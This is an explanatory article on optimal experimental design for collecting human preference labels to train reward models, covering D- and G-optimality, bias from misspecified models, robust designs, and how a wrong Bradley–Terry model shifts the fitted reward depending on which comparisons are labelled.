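# Optimal design of human feedback when the preference model is wrong

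## What does it mean to design a human feedback budget optimally?

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics for choosing where to take measurements when each one uses limited resources. In 1918, the Danish statistician Kirstine Smith worked out the best points at which to measure polynomial curves, and for most of the next century people applied the field on farms, in factories and in laboratories. Researchers now also apply it to collecting people's opinions of language model outputs.

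Those opinions matter because developers train on them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a passage, and they want it to give answers that people like. Writing ideal answers by hand is slow, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to write. Comparing two answers is much easier, so a judge reads a prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one. In an example from a dataset called PRISM, the prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The judge preferred the other, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a warning that political positions can change. The developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer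 a score, to thousands of such comparisons. They then train the language model to write answers with high scores.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) starts from the fact that a language model can produce extra answers cheaply, while each human label is expensive. In one of its experiments, each of 175 prompts has eight answers, which make 28 possible pairs per prompt and 4,900 in total. These 4,900 pairs are the candidate pool, and only 175 of them receive a label, which is the feedback budget. Developers often have to choose which pairs to label before any labels come in, because sending annotators one large batch is easier than consulting them pair by pair.

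The obvious way to choose comparisons is at random, but this is sometimes very wasteful. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) construct an extreme case, a large pool in which a single comparison carries all the information about one property of the answers. Drawing 500 comparisons at random from such a pool of 1,000 leaves a 50% chance of learning nothing about that property. Choosing better requires estimating how informative a comparison will be before anyone labels it, which in turn requires a model of how judges choose.

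### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's score minus B's score. If the gap is 0, the judge is equally likely to pick either answer. The judge picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in score.

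The scores themselves need some form before anyone can fit them. A language model turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and the simplest reward model is a weighted sum of those numbers. Write x for the embedding of A minus the embedding of B, and θ for the unknown weights. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(xᵀθ).

This is ordinary logistic regression, with x as the features of the comparison. The researcher estimates θ by maximum likelihood, picking the weights that make the observed verdicts most probable. The number of features, d, is large. Liu and colleagues list embeddings of 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

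The design calculation makes a simplifying assumption that the embedding is fixed and only the last layer of weights is unknown. In practice, developers usually train the whole network behind the reward model, including the embedding. Liu and colleagues remark that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are.

### Precision as a matrix

A design ξ is a list of shares. It assigns a share ξᵢ of the budget to comparison i, and the shares add up to 1, so that with n labels comparison i gets about nξᵢ of them. (The same comparison can go to several judges.) The information matrix of the design is

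M(ξ) = Σᵢ ξᵢ wᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, with wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the judge prefers the first answer in comparison i.

The weight w is the variance of a yes-or-no verdict. It equals 0.25 when the two answers are evenly matched, 0.0475 when one wins 95% of the time, and about 0.01 when one wins 99%. Paying for a verdict that everybody can predict is pointless. The product xᵢxᵢᵀ is a d-by-d matrix that records the direction in which the two answers differ. The direction matters because comparing two answers that differ only in length gives information about the weight on length but not the weight on politeness.

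If the model is correct and n is large, the covariance matrix of the estimated θ is close to M(ξ)⁻¹/n, so the estimated score gap for any comparison x has variance of about xᵀM(ξ)⁻¹x/n. Doubling the number of labels halves this variance, and a better design can reduce it without extra labels.

Designs are hard to compare because M is a matrix, and two matrices often have no natural order. One design may estimate the weight on length very precisely, while another does so for the weight on politeness. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) notes that a single design is rarely better than all others in every direction. Statisticians therefore reduce the matrix to a single number, which they can do in several ways.

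A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M(ξ). The region of θ values compatible with the data is roughly an ellipsoid whose volume shrinks as the determinant grows, so this design makes the region as small as possible. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of xᵀM(ξ)⁻¹x over the candidate pool, which makes the least certain prediction as certain as possible. Other criteria include that of Han and colleagues, which weights errors in θ by how much they harm the final language model.

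Statisticians measure how close a design is to the best one by its D-efficiency, which is the d-th root of its determinant divided by the d-th root of the best determinant. A design with a D-efficiency of 50% needs twice as many labels as the best design to reach the same determinant.

### The equivalence theorem

The D-criterion is about parameters and the G-criterion is about predictions. There is no obvious reason for them to pick the same design. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that for linear models with constant noise (where every w is the same and drops out) they do. For such a model these three statements are equivalent:

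- ξ maximises the determinant of M(ξ);
- ξ minimises the largest value of xᵀM(ξ)⁻¹x;
- the largest value of xᵀM(ξ)⁻¹x is exactly d, the number of parameters.

The proof starts with the average of xᵀM⁻¹x over the design's points, weighted by their shares of the budget. This average is d for every design, because it equals the trace of M⁻¹M, which is the d-by-d identity matrix. A maximum cannot be lower than an average, so no design can have a largest scaled variance below d. If a small share of the budget moves proportionally from all the existing points to some point x, the logarithm of the determinant changes at the rate xᵀM⁻¹x − d. So if any x in the pool had a scaled variance above d, moving budget to it would raise the determinant, and the design would not be D-optimal. The largest scaled variance of a D-optimal design is therefore d, the lowest possible value. Conversely, if a design's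 largest scaled variance is d, no small shift can improve it, and because the log-determinant is a concave function of M, the design is D-optimal.

Much of the value of *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* is practical. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out, one can check a proposed design without comparing it with every rival. If the design's largest scaled variance is d, the design is optimal.

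### A straight line, worked through

Suppose the truth is a straight line, θ₀ + θ₁x, and the experimenter can measure it at any x from −1 to 1. Each measurement y is the line's value at x plus noise with variance 1. There are two parameters, so d = 2, and a measurement at x has the feature vector (1, x).

Put half the measurements at −1 and half at 1. The information matrix is then

M = ½(1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1) + ½(1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1),

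in which the off-diagonal entries cancel and leave the identity matrix. The scaled variance of the fitted line at x is 1 + x². It equals 1 in the middle and rises to 2 at the ends. The largest value is 2, which is d, so by the theorem this design is both D-optimal and G-optimal. With 100 measurements the fitted line has a variance of 0.01 in the middle and 0.02 at the ends.

Spreading the measurements evenly over the interval does worse, because two points far apart determine a slope much more precisely than two points close together. The average of x² over the interval is 1/3, so M has 1 and 1/3 on its diagonal, and the scaled variance is 1 + 3x², with a maximum of 4. Matching the worst-case precision of 100 measurements at the ends takes 200 evenly spread ones. The D-efficiency of the even spread is √(1/3), or 58%.

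The best design here uses only two of infinitely many possible points, and optimal designs typically need few. M is symmetric, so it has only d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, and a weighted average of a few such matrices can always reproduce a weighted average of many. Mukherjee and colleagues state that an optimal design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct points. Polynomials in one variable need even fewer. Khuri and colleagues describe a 1954 result by de la Garza that, for a polynomial of degree p, p + 1 well-placed points can exactly reproduce the information matrix of any larger design. For example, a straight line needs two points and a parabola needs three.

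The limit is less useful for reward models. With 4,096 features, d(d + 1)/2 is about 8.4 million, while the largest candidate pool that Han and colleagues use has 160,800 pairs. If there are fewer than d distinct comparisons, the matrix has no inverse, and the labels carry no information about some combinations of weights. The slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* address this by adding a prior, a mild assumption that the weights are small. The sparse designs in textbooks appear only if the researcher first cuts the features down to a few dozen or so.

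### Why the best comparisons depend on the answer

In the straight-line example, M depends only on where the experimenter measures. For comparisons, M also depends on the weights w, which depend on the probabilities p, which in turn depend on θ. Choosing the best comparisons would therefore require already knowing θ, which the labels are meant to estimate.

With a single feature, for example, the information in one label is x²w, where x is the feature difference between the two answers. A wider difference raises x² but lowers w, because the judge's choice becomes more predictable. If the pool contains every possible difference, the most informative comparison is the one where xθ is about 2.4, and the judge then prefers the better answer roughly 92% of the time. The best difference is therefore 2.4 if θ is 1, and 1.2 if θ is 2. A researcher who guesses that θ is 1 when it is really 2 will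 choose comparisons whose outcome is more than 99% certain, and each label will carry 43% of the information it could have carried. If the researcher guesses 2 and the truth is 1, each label will carry 58%.

(This also qualifies a common rule of thumb, that the best comparisons are those with even odds. The rule holds among comparisons with the same x. Two identical answers have perfectly even odds, and comparing them teaches nothing.)

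Idais (2026), in *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty*, works out a similar case for a logistic curve with intercept and slope both equal to 3, for x between 0 and 1. The best design uses x = 0 and about x = 0.675, rather than the two ends as it would for a straight line, because the outcome is already 99.8% certain at x = 1.

Khuri and colleagues call this the design dependence problem, and in 2006 they considered it largely unresolved. The oldest remedy, which Chernoff proposed in 1953, is to take a best guess at θ and use the design that would be optimal if the guess were right. One can also label in stages and update the guess after each, or average the criterion over a range of plausible values. For reward models, Mukherjee and colleagues leave the weights w out of the matrix, so the design depends only on the features, but this treats comparisons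 with nearly certain outcomes as being as informative as close ones. Han and colleagues, also for reward models, use the language model's parameters from before any feedback, and they prove that the loss from this substitution stays within a factor that depends on how far those parameters are from the right ones.

A poor guess often reduces efficiency only slightly. When Idais let the intercept and slope vary widely around 3, each with a standard deviation of about 2.9, the design for the single best guess kept 93 to 94% of the attainable D-efficiency on average. The loss is larger in the one-feature case above, but collecting more labels makes up for it because the estimate still converges to the right θ.

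### Variance error and bias error

Everything so far assumes that a right θ exists. The model is misspecified if no value of θ makes σ(xᵀθ) equal to the true preference probability for every comparison. For example, quality may not be a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Liu and colleagues also point out that the judges may not share a single set of weights, although the basic model treats them as one judge. The proofs of Han and colleagues assume that the model can match the truth, but they accept that this may hold only approximately for large neural networks.

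The error of any estimate has two parts. For a predicted value,

mean squared error = variance + (bias)².

The variance is how much the predictions would vary if one repeated the whole exercise with new labels. The bias is the distance between their average and the truth. Khuri and colleagues define a good design as one that minimises the sum of the two terms, and they describe the D- and G-criteria as based on variance. Even a correct logistic model has some bias in small samples, but this bias shrinks toward zero as labels accumulate, unlike the bias from a misspecified model.

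In the earlier example of the line from −1 to 1, with half the measurements at each end and noise of variance 1, the variance in the middle is 1/n. If the model is wrong and the fitted line is also off by 0.1 there, this bias adds 0.01 to the mean squared error for every n. At 100 measurements, the variance and the squared bias are equal. At 10,000, the variance has fallen to 0.0001, and the bias makes up 99% of the error. From then on, taking more measurements or placing them to lower the variance barely reduces the error.

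The D-optimal design minimizes variance error for a given budget, but M(ξ) doesn't account for bias. In the straight-line case, the design takes all its measurements at the ends of the interval, which is sensible only if the true function is a line. If the function curves even slightly, the error also includes bias.

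## How badly do D- and G-optimal designs fail when the fitted curve is slightly wrong?

Until the late 1950s, most statisticians who worked on optimal design considered only variance error. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, objected that this leads to advice no sensible experimenter would follow. Suppose a chemist wants to know how the yield of a reaction changes with temperature within ten degrees or so of the current setting, a range Box and Draper call the region of interest. The equipment can probably handle a much wider range, the region of operability. If yield were a straight-line function of temperature, the chemist should run the reaction at the hottest and coldest settings the equipment allows. But a line that fits well over twenty degrees may fit badly over two hundred, and measurements from the far ends would then distort the estimate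 in the middle.

Box and Draper instead assumed that the model is always wrong to some extent. They judged a design by the mean squared error of the fitted curve, averaged over the region of interest.

### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Let x be the temperature, rescaled so that the region of interest runs from −1 to 1. The true response is φ₀ + φ₁x + φ₂x², but the experimenter fits a straight line by least squares. The noise has variance σ², and the n measurements lie symmetrically around 0. The design then affects the average error only through c, the mean of x² over the measurements. The square root of c is the root-mean-square spread of the points, which is 1 if half the measurements are at each end and 0.58 if they are evenly spread.

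The x² term doesn't change the fitted slope, because it is the same on both sides of zero. It does change the fitted intercept, which is just the average of all the measurements and therefore includes an extra φ₂c. On average the fitted line is (φ₀ + φ₂c) + φ₁x, so it misses the truth by φ₂(c − x²). Its variance at x is σ²(1 + x²/c)/n. Adding the variance to the squared bias and integrating from −1 to 1 gives

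integrated error = (2σ²/n)(1 + 1/(3c)) + 2φ₂²[(c − 1/3)² + 4/45].

*Robustness of Design* (Wiens, 2015) introduces the subject with this formula, and Box and Draper's version differs only in scale. The first term is the variance error, which falls as c grows, so an experimenter who worries only about variance should spread the points as far as possible. The second term is the bias error, which is smallest when c is 1/3. The 4/45 remains under every design because no straight line can fit a parabola exactly.

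The best compromise depends on α = φ₂√n/σ, the curvature divided by the random error in an average of n measurements. Experimenters don't know α in advance, but Box and Draper argued that they usually choose the region and the type of curve so that the bias is no larger than the random error, and that in a typical case the two are about equal. Box and Draper then calculated the α that makes bias and random error equal at the best design, and repeated the calculation for other ratios of bias to random error.

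| Error at the best design | α | Best spread, √c |
|---|---|---|
| Variance only | 0 | as wide as possible |
| Variance four times the bias | 1.82 | 0.72 |
| Variance equal to the bias | 4.49 | 0.62 |
| Bias only | infinite | 0.58 |

When variance and bias contribute equally, the best spread is 0.62, almost the same as if variance didn't matter. Even when variance contributes four times as much as bias, the best spread is 0.72, still well inside the region. Box and Draper called this result somewhat remarkable. They suggested that if an experimenter has to ignore one kind of error to keep the problem simple, it may be better to ignore variance.

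### How far the result goes

The main weakness is the assumption about what is typical. Box and Draper admit that it is imprecise and expect considerable deviations from it in practice. If α is below 0.5, the best spread is more than 1, and an experimenter who can't leave the region of interest should take all measurements at its ends. *Optimal Spacing in Regression Analysis* (David and Arens, 1959) describes such a case, in which someone has to calibrate many instruments whose response is nearly linear over the relevant range. Two settings may be accurate enough, especially if changing the setting is more trouble than repeating a measurement.

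The table also assumes that the truth is exactly quadratic. If it is, only the spread of the measurements matters, and putting half of them at −0.58 and half at 0.58 is as good as spacing them evenly. The two designs are no longer equivalent if the truth has a cubic term. The straight line closest to x³ over the whole interval has a slope of 0.6, and evenly spread measurements recover it. Measurements at the two ends give a slope of 1, and those at ±0.58 give 1/3. The integrated squared bias from the cubic term is then 3.3 times the minimum for measurements at the ends and twice the minimum for those at ±0.58.

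Box and Draper prove a general version of this. Suppose the experimenter fits a polynomial of degree d₁ and the true curve is a polynomial of higher degree d₂. The average squared bias is smallest when the design's moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) match those of a uniform distribution over the region, up to order d₁ + d₂. This makes sense because least squares finds the polynomial closest to the true curve at the measured points. If those points are spread uniformly over the region, that polynomial is also the closest over the whole region.

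So an experimenter who knew only that the truth was some polynomial, and who had no noise to deal with, should spread the measurements evenly. Box and Draper didn't recommend this as a universal rule. Real relationships are usually smooth, which makes the low-order terms more important than the high-order ones, and other designs may then do as well or better. The result also depends on Box and Draper's choice to weight all parts of the region equally. As Wiens explains, an experimenter who cares more about some values of x should give them more weight when defining bias, which changes the design that minimises it.

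The results for several variables are similar. When the region is a sphere in k variables and only bias matters, the root-mean-square distance of the points from the centre should be √(k/(k + 2)) times the radius, which is 0.71 of the radius for two variables and 0.85 for five. When variance contributes as much error as bias, the best distance is only slightly larger. Saddle-shaped surfaces, which curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, can be an exception. If the curvatures cancel exactly, they no longer shift the fitted plane, and the widest possible design is best again. Box and Draper consider this case very untypical.

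Draper and Guttman (1992), in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, instead treat the missing curvature as random. They consider factorial designs, which combine a high and a low setting of each variable. In their typical case, the curvature at most doubles the error variance anywhere in the region. For two to eight variables, with no extra measurements at the centre, their formula then puts the points at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 of the radius. This agrees with the 1959 conclusion, although Draper co-wrote both papers. *Simulation Designs for Quadratic Response Surface Models* applies the 1959 criterion one degree higher, to quadratic models of computer simulations, where the omitted terms are cubic.

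### Why a larger budget makes the optimal design relatively worse

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the curvature φ₂ is 0.1. This departure from linearity is small, because the true curve is never more than 0.067 from the best straight line, or a fifteenth of the noise in a single measurement.

If half the measurements are at each end, c is 1 and the integrated error is 8/(3n) + 0.0107. If they are evenly spread, c is 1/3 and the error is 4/n + 0.0018. A design that puts half the measurements at the ends and spreads the rest evenly has an error of 3/n + 0.0040.

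| Measurements | All at the two ends | Evenly spread | Half at the ends, half spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0640 | 0.0818 | 0.0640 |
| 150 | 0.0284 | 0.0284 | 0.0240 |
| 1,500 | 0.0124 | 0.0044 | 0.0060 |
| 15,000 | 0.0108 | 0.0020 | 0.0042 |
| Unlimited | 0.0107 | 0.0018 | 0.0040 |

With 50 measurements, the D-optimal design beats the even spread. With 1,500, its error is 2.8 times as large, and 86% of that error is bias. The two designs are level when

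n = 1.5σ²/φ₂²,

which is 150 here. Doubling the curvature brings the crossover down to about 38 measurements, and halving it raises the crossover to 600.

The crossover comes late because it compares the two ends only with an even design, which is not the best alternative for small budgets. At 150 measurements, a spread of 0.79 has an error of 0.0239, and both designs have errors about 19% higher. The two ends are the best symmetric design only up to 25 measurements. By 1,500 measurements, the best spread is 0.63, and the even design is within about 3% of the lowest possible error.

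The possible losses are also unequal. If the truth is a straight line, spreading the measurements evenly makes the integrated error 50% larger than placing them at the ends, and extra measurements can make up for this. If the truth is curved, the error from measuring at the ends can be up to six times that of the even spread. Extra measurements can't make up for this because they reduce only the variance, and low variance was the D-optimal design's one advantage. In this example, more than 450 evenly spread measurements have a smaller error than any number of measurements at the ends.

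G-optimality doesn't protect against this either, even though it concerns the worst prediction rather than the average one. With all the measurements at the ends, the bias is 0.1(1 − x²), which is zero at the ends and largest in the middle, so the fit is least accurate where its standard error is smallest. With 1,500 measurements, the standard error in the middle is 0.026 and the bias is 0.1, so a 95% confidence interval for the curve's height there would contain the true value only about 3% of the time.

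The largest mean squared error anywhere on the interval is then 0.0107 for measuring at the ends and 0.0071 for the even spread. By this measure, the even spread becomes better than the ends at 540 measurements rather than 150. An intermediate spread of 0.75 lowers the largest error to 0.0038. This is wider than the spread that minimises the average error, because an even spread moves much of the bias to the ends, where the variance is also highest. Box and Draper left the worst-point criterion for later work.

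### Why two points cannot reveal curvature

The experimenter cannot tell from measurements at x = −1 and x = 1 alone that the straight line is wrong. At both points x² equals 1, so the parabola φ₀ + φ₁x + φ₂x² has the same height there as the line (φ₀ + φ₂) + φ₁x. Any measurements at these points are therefore as probable under the line as under the parabola. The fitted line passes through the average measurement at each end, so the residuals contain only noise, however strongly the curve bends in between.

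The same is true of any design with only as many distinct points as the model has parameters. *Robust Designs for Approximately Polynomial Regression* notes that such designs give no way to check how well the model fits. A test for lack of fit needs measurements at additional points. Box and Draper made the ability to detect a wrong model their second requirement for a good design, after accuracy.

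Even if the line passes such a test, using the optimal design isn't safe, as Huber (2009) explains in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*. In work published in 1975, he had found that a departure from linearity can be too small to detect statistically but still large enough for the evenly spread design to outperform the optimal one.

In the example with curvature 0.1, even an evenly spread design estimates the curvature with a standard error of 0.27 at the crossover of 150 measurements, nearly three times the curvature itself. At 1,500 measurements the standard error is 0.087, and a test at the 5% level would detect the curvature only about one time in five. Yet measuring at the ends nearly triples the error at that budget. An experimenter who tests for curvature, finds nothing significant and moves all later measurements to the ends will usually have made the wrong choice.

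Huber calls the effect much less dramatic than a well-known failure of the standard deviation as an estimate of the spread of a set of measurements. The standard deviation is 12% more efficient than the mean absolute deviation if the errors follow a normal distribution exactly, but it loses this advantage if just over two measurements in a thousand have three times the usual noise.

Herzberg (1981), in *The Robust Design of Experiments*, gives advice that fits these results. The experimenter should first decide on the most complex model that might be necessary. If that isn't feasible, the most sensible design has distinct points that cover the region, even though it loses some efficiency if a simple model turns out to be adequate.

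### Which departures should the experimenter worry about?

Curvature is only one way a line can be wrong. To design against errors in general, the experimenter must say which errors are possible. Statisticians have disagreed about which errors to allow since the 1970s, and their answers lead to very different designs.

The true curve is θ₀ + θ₁x + ψ(x), where ψ is the departure from the line. Huber's 1975 approach takes θ₀ + θ₁x to be the best straight-line approximation over the interval and requires the total squared departure, the integral of ψ², to be small. Within that limit, ψ can take any shape. The parabola above has a total of 0.0018. A minimax design, which minimizes the worst error over all permitted departures, then spreads its measurements over the interval.

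Marcus and Sacks (1976), Li and Notz (1982) and Pesotchinsky, in *Optimal Robust Designs* (1982), limited how far the true curve could differ from the line at each point, for example to at most 0.1 anywhere. Wiens reports that the resulting designs commonly put all their measurements at a few extreme points. He considers them "clearly not robust" because they rule out any investigation of the curve between those points. *Bias Constrained Minimax Robust Designs* describes the set of allowed departures as rather thin and the concentration at the extremes as apparently unavoidable.

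A simple case shows why measuring only at the two ends works so well when ψ(x) is limited at each point. Suppose ψ(x) can be anything between −ε and ε, and the aim is to estimate θ₀ and θ₁. In a symmetric design, the error that ψ causes in the slope is the average of xψ(x) divided by the average of x². The worst departure is +ε at every measured point on the right and −ε at every measured point on the left, which gives a slope error of ε times the average of |x| divided by the average of x². At the two ends both averages are 1, so the error is ε. For an even spread they are 1/2 and 1/3, so the error is 1.5ε. No symmetric design can do better than ε, because |x| is never smaller than x² on this interval. The worst error in the intercept is ε for every symmetric design. Measuring at the ends therefore minimises the worst bias as well as the variance.

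Other results are similar. Tang (1993), in *Minimax Regression Designs Under Uniform Departure Models*, studied models that may be wrong by up to a fixed amount at any point. He found that Kiefer and Wolfowitz's classical design for extrapolation, which they derived without allowing for such error, is minimax against these departures. Pesotchinsky found that some standard designs for several variables, including factorial ones, remain very efficient when the error is limited at each point, if the experimenter chooses the high and low settings well.

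Huber's limit on the total also has a problem, which Wiens acknowledges. A very tall, narrow spike adds almost nothing to the integral of ψ², but if it falls on a measured point, it can throw the estimate off by any amount. Every design that uses a finite list of points, including the evenly spaced one, therefore has an infinite worst-case error. Only a design spread continuously over the interval has a finite worst case, and it would require infinitely many measurements. Wiens replies that approximating a design that guards against realistic departures is better than solving an unrealistically narrow problem exactly. *Jittering and Clustering* (2023) instead proposes placing the points at random. The worst-case error is then finite even for very broad sets of departures, because a narrow spike is unlikely to coincide with points that aren't fixed in advance.

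Part of the disagreement is about what the fitted line is supposed to estimate. If the departure ψ is +ε everywhere to the right of zero and −ε everywhere to the left, the evenly spread design overestimates θ₁ by 1.5ε, while the design that uses only the ends overestimates it by ε. The even spread is therefore worse for estimating θ₁. But the true curve now includes an upward step, and the straight line closest to it has a slope of θ₁ + 1.5ε. The even spread estimates that slope correctly, while the ends-only design underestimates it by 0.5ε. An experimenter who believes in a real underlying θ₁, with ψ as a nuisance added to it, should prefer the ends-only design, and one who just wants the line that best describes the true curve over the interval should prefer the even spread.

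The other part is how abruptly the departure from the line can change from one point to the next. Suppose the experimenter does want the best-fitting line, but the departure could be +ε or −ε at the measured points and zero everywhere else. The best-fitting line stays the same, because a few isolated points don't affect an integral, and measuring at the ends is again safer.

This argument fails if x can take only a limited number of values, because x then has no values between the points. Li (1984) studied this case in *Robust Regression Designs when the Design Space Consists of Finitely Many Points* and found results quite different from those for a whole interval. The best design often used more than two points, and Wiens describes the measurements as spread out near the ends. A pool of candidate comparisons is also finite, so it is closer to Li's setting than to a continuous interval.

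The case for spreading measurements out is therefore strongest when the departure from the model is smooth and the aim is the best overall approximation. Both conditions hold for the parabola and are plausible for many physical relationships, where a curve rarely jumps at exactly the temperatures the chemist chose. If the aim is instead to recover a particular slope that exists independently of the departure, a small limit on the model's error at each point can justify the classical design.

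## When the preference model is wrong, what does the fitted reward measure?

In the straight-line examples, the model was wrong because it left out one term, but preference models can be wrong in more ways than that. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. In the first, the probability that judges prefer one answer to another doesn't depend on the gap between the answers' scores in the way the model assumes. In the second, it does, but the true scores don't have the form that the researcher fits, such as a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers.

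### How judges depart from the model

Pooling labels from many people can break the Bradley–Terry model even if every judge obeys it. Suppose half the judges see a gap of 2 points between answers A and B and another 2 points between B and C, while the other half pick at random. In the pooled labels, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for differences between raters, describes the pooled reward model as a fit to an average rater who corresponds to no individual annotator.

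Preferences can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looks for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, it rejects the hypothesis that some set of scores produced the win rates, at the 1% level. The votes come from many people and prompts, so the cycles needn't exist in any one person's judgments.

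Other data show fewer cycles. In *TASTE* (2026), designers judged AI-generated graphics on nine criteria. Random orderings would have produced cycles 21% of the time. The observed rate was at or below this for all nine criteria and significantly below it for four, which suggests a weak shared order with a lot of noise. Even when a test finds no cycles, failing to reject transitivity isn't evidence that it holds, as Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*.

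The evidence for omitted features is stronger. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They compared the usual ranking of 116 language models with one that also accounts for formatting, length and vocabulary. An increase of one standard deviation went with 11% higher odds of winning for use of bold text, 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. Including all the measured features moved 36 models by at least ten places. These are associations, and a longer answer may win because it is more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues also found no sign in external benchmarks that the adjusted ranking measures capability better.

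The model labelled A won 49.94% of these votes, so position had no detectable effect on them. Position mattered more for the language models that stood in for people in *PRISM-X* (2026). They ranked the first of four randomly ordered answers best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. Random ordering stops a position effect from favouring any particular answer, but the effect still moves the pooled votes closer to 50–50.

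Finally, the assumed link between scores and probabilities can have the wrong shape. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that the same score gap produces more lopsided votes when the two language models are related. For two versions of one model, the log-odds are 1.37 times what the scores imply, so a predicted 70% becomes 76%. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. These scores rate language models averaged over many prompts, while a reward model scores single answers. Bakshi and colleagues leave open whether the effect carries over. In simulated control tasks, *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms tested did significantly worse when they assumed a logistic link but the true link was linear.

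### The best-fitting parameter

Maximum likelihood still produces an estimate when the preference model is wrong, and that estimate converges as the number of labels grows. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what it converges to.

Let pᵢ be the true probability that a judge prefers the first answer in comparison i, and qᵢ = σ(xᵢᵀθ) the model's prediction. Maximum likelihood minimises the average log loss, which for one label from comparison i has the expected value

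−pᵢ log qᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ).

This is the sum of two parts. One is the entropy of pᵢ, the unavoidable uncertainty of the verdict, which doesn't depend on θ. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ) = pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)),

which is zero if qᵢ equals pᵢ and positive otherwise. If comparison i gets a share ξᵢ of the labels, the estimate therefore converges to

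θ*(ξ) = the θ that minimises Σᵢ ξᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ σ(xᵢᵀθ)).

This is the best-fitting parameter, and it depends on the design. In the classical theory, the shares ξᵢ determine only how precisely the labels estimate a fixed θ. Under a wrong model, they also determine which θ the labels estimate. A comparison that nobody asks about has a share of zero, so the model's error on it doesn't affect the fit.

If the model is correct, a single θ makes every divergence zero, and the shares don't affect the target. If the model is wrong, reducing the error on one comparison usually increases the error on another, and the shares determine which errors matter most.

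Pukdee and colleagues tested the convergence on artificial data. They changed the true probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the fitted scores fell to 0.07, against 0.10 under a correct model. But the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, against 2.8 points under the correct model. The test confirms that the estimate converges to the predicted target, but it doesn't show how far changing the design moves that target, because all the comparisons came from the same distribution.

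When the model omits a feature, the value a fitted weight converges to can depend on which answers are compared. Suppose being more accurate adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of being preferred and being longer adds 0.5, but the model includes only accuracy. The fitted weight on accuracy converges to 1.5 if the more accurate answer is always the longer one, 0.5 if it is always the shorter one, and 0.94 if the two cases are equally common.

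A wrong link function has a similar effect. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French arena, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully. Suppose one verdict in ten is a coin toss, and the other nine follow the Bradley–Terry model with a weight of 1 on each feature. Comparisons with a feature difference of 1 then give a fitted weight of 0.89, and those with a difference of 4 give 0.66, because random verdicts lower the fitted weight more when the outcome would otherwise be nearly certain. If the design includes some pairs that differ only in politeness, by 1, and others that differ only in length, by 4, the fitted reward overstates the value of politeness relative to length by 34%.

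### Three answers in a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. This can happen even when every judge has a consistent ranking. For example, 80% of the judges could be split equally among the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other 20% equally among the three reverse orders.

If the researcher asks about all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, by symmetry. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, and each prediction is wrong by ten percentage points.

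Now suppose the researcher asks only about A–B and B–C. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, so A's score converges to log 1.5 = 0.41 above B's, and B's to 0.41 above C's. The gap between A and C is then 0.81, and the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. The truth is 40%. Leaving out a different pair changes the winner:

| Comparisons asked | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | Truth |
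|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | three-way tie | none missing | |
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A beats C 69% | 40% |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | B beats A 69% | 40% |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | C beats B 69% | 40% |

The answer that loses the missing comparison always ranks first. Asking about all three pairs doesn't prevent this unless the labels are balanced across the pairs. If A–B and B–C each get 40% of the labels and C–A gets 20%, A still ranks first, and the model predicts that A beats C 55% of the time.

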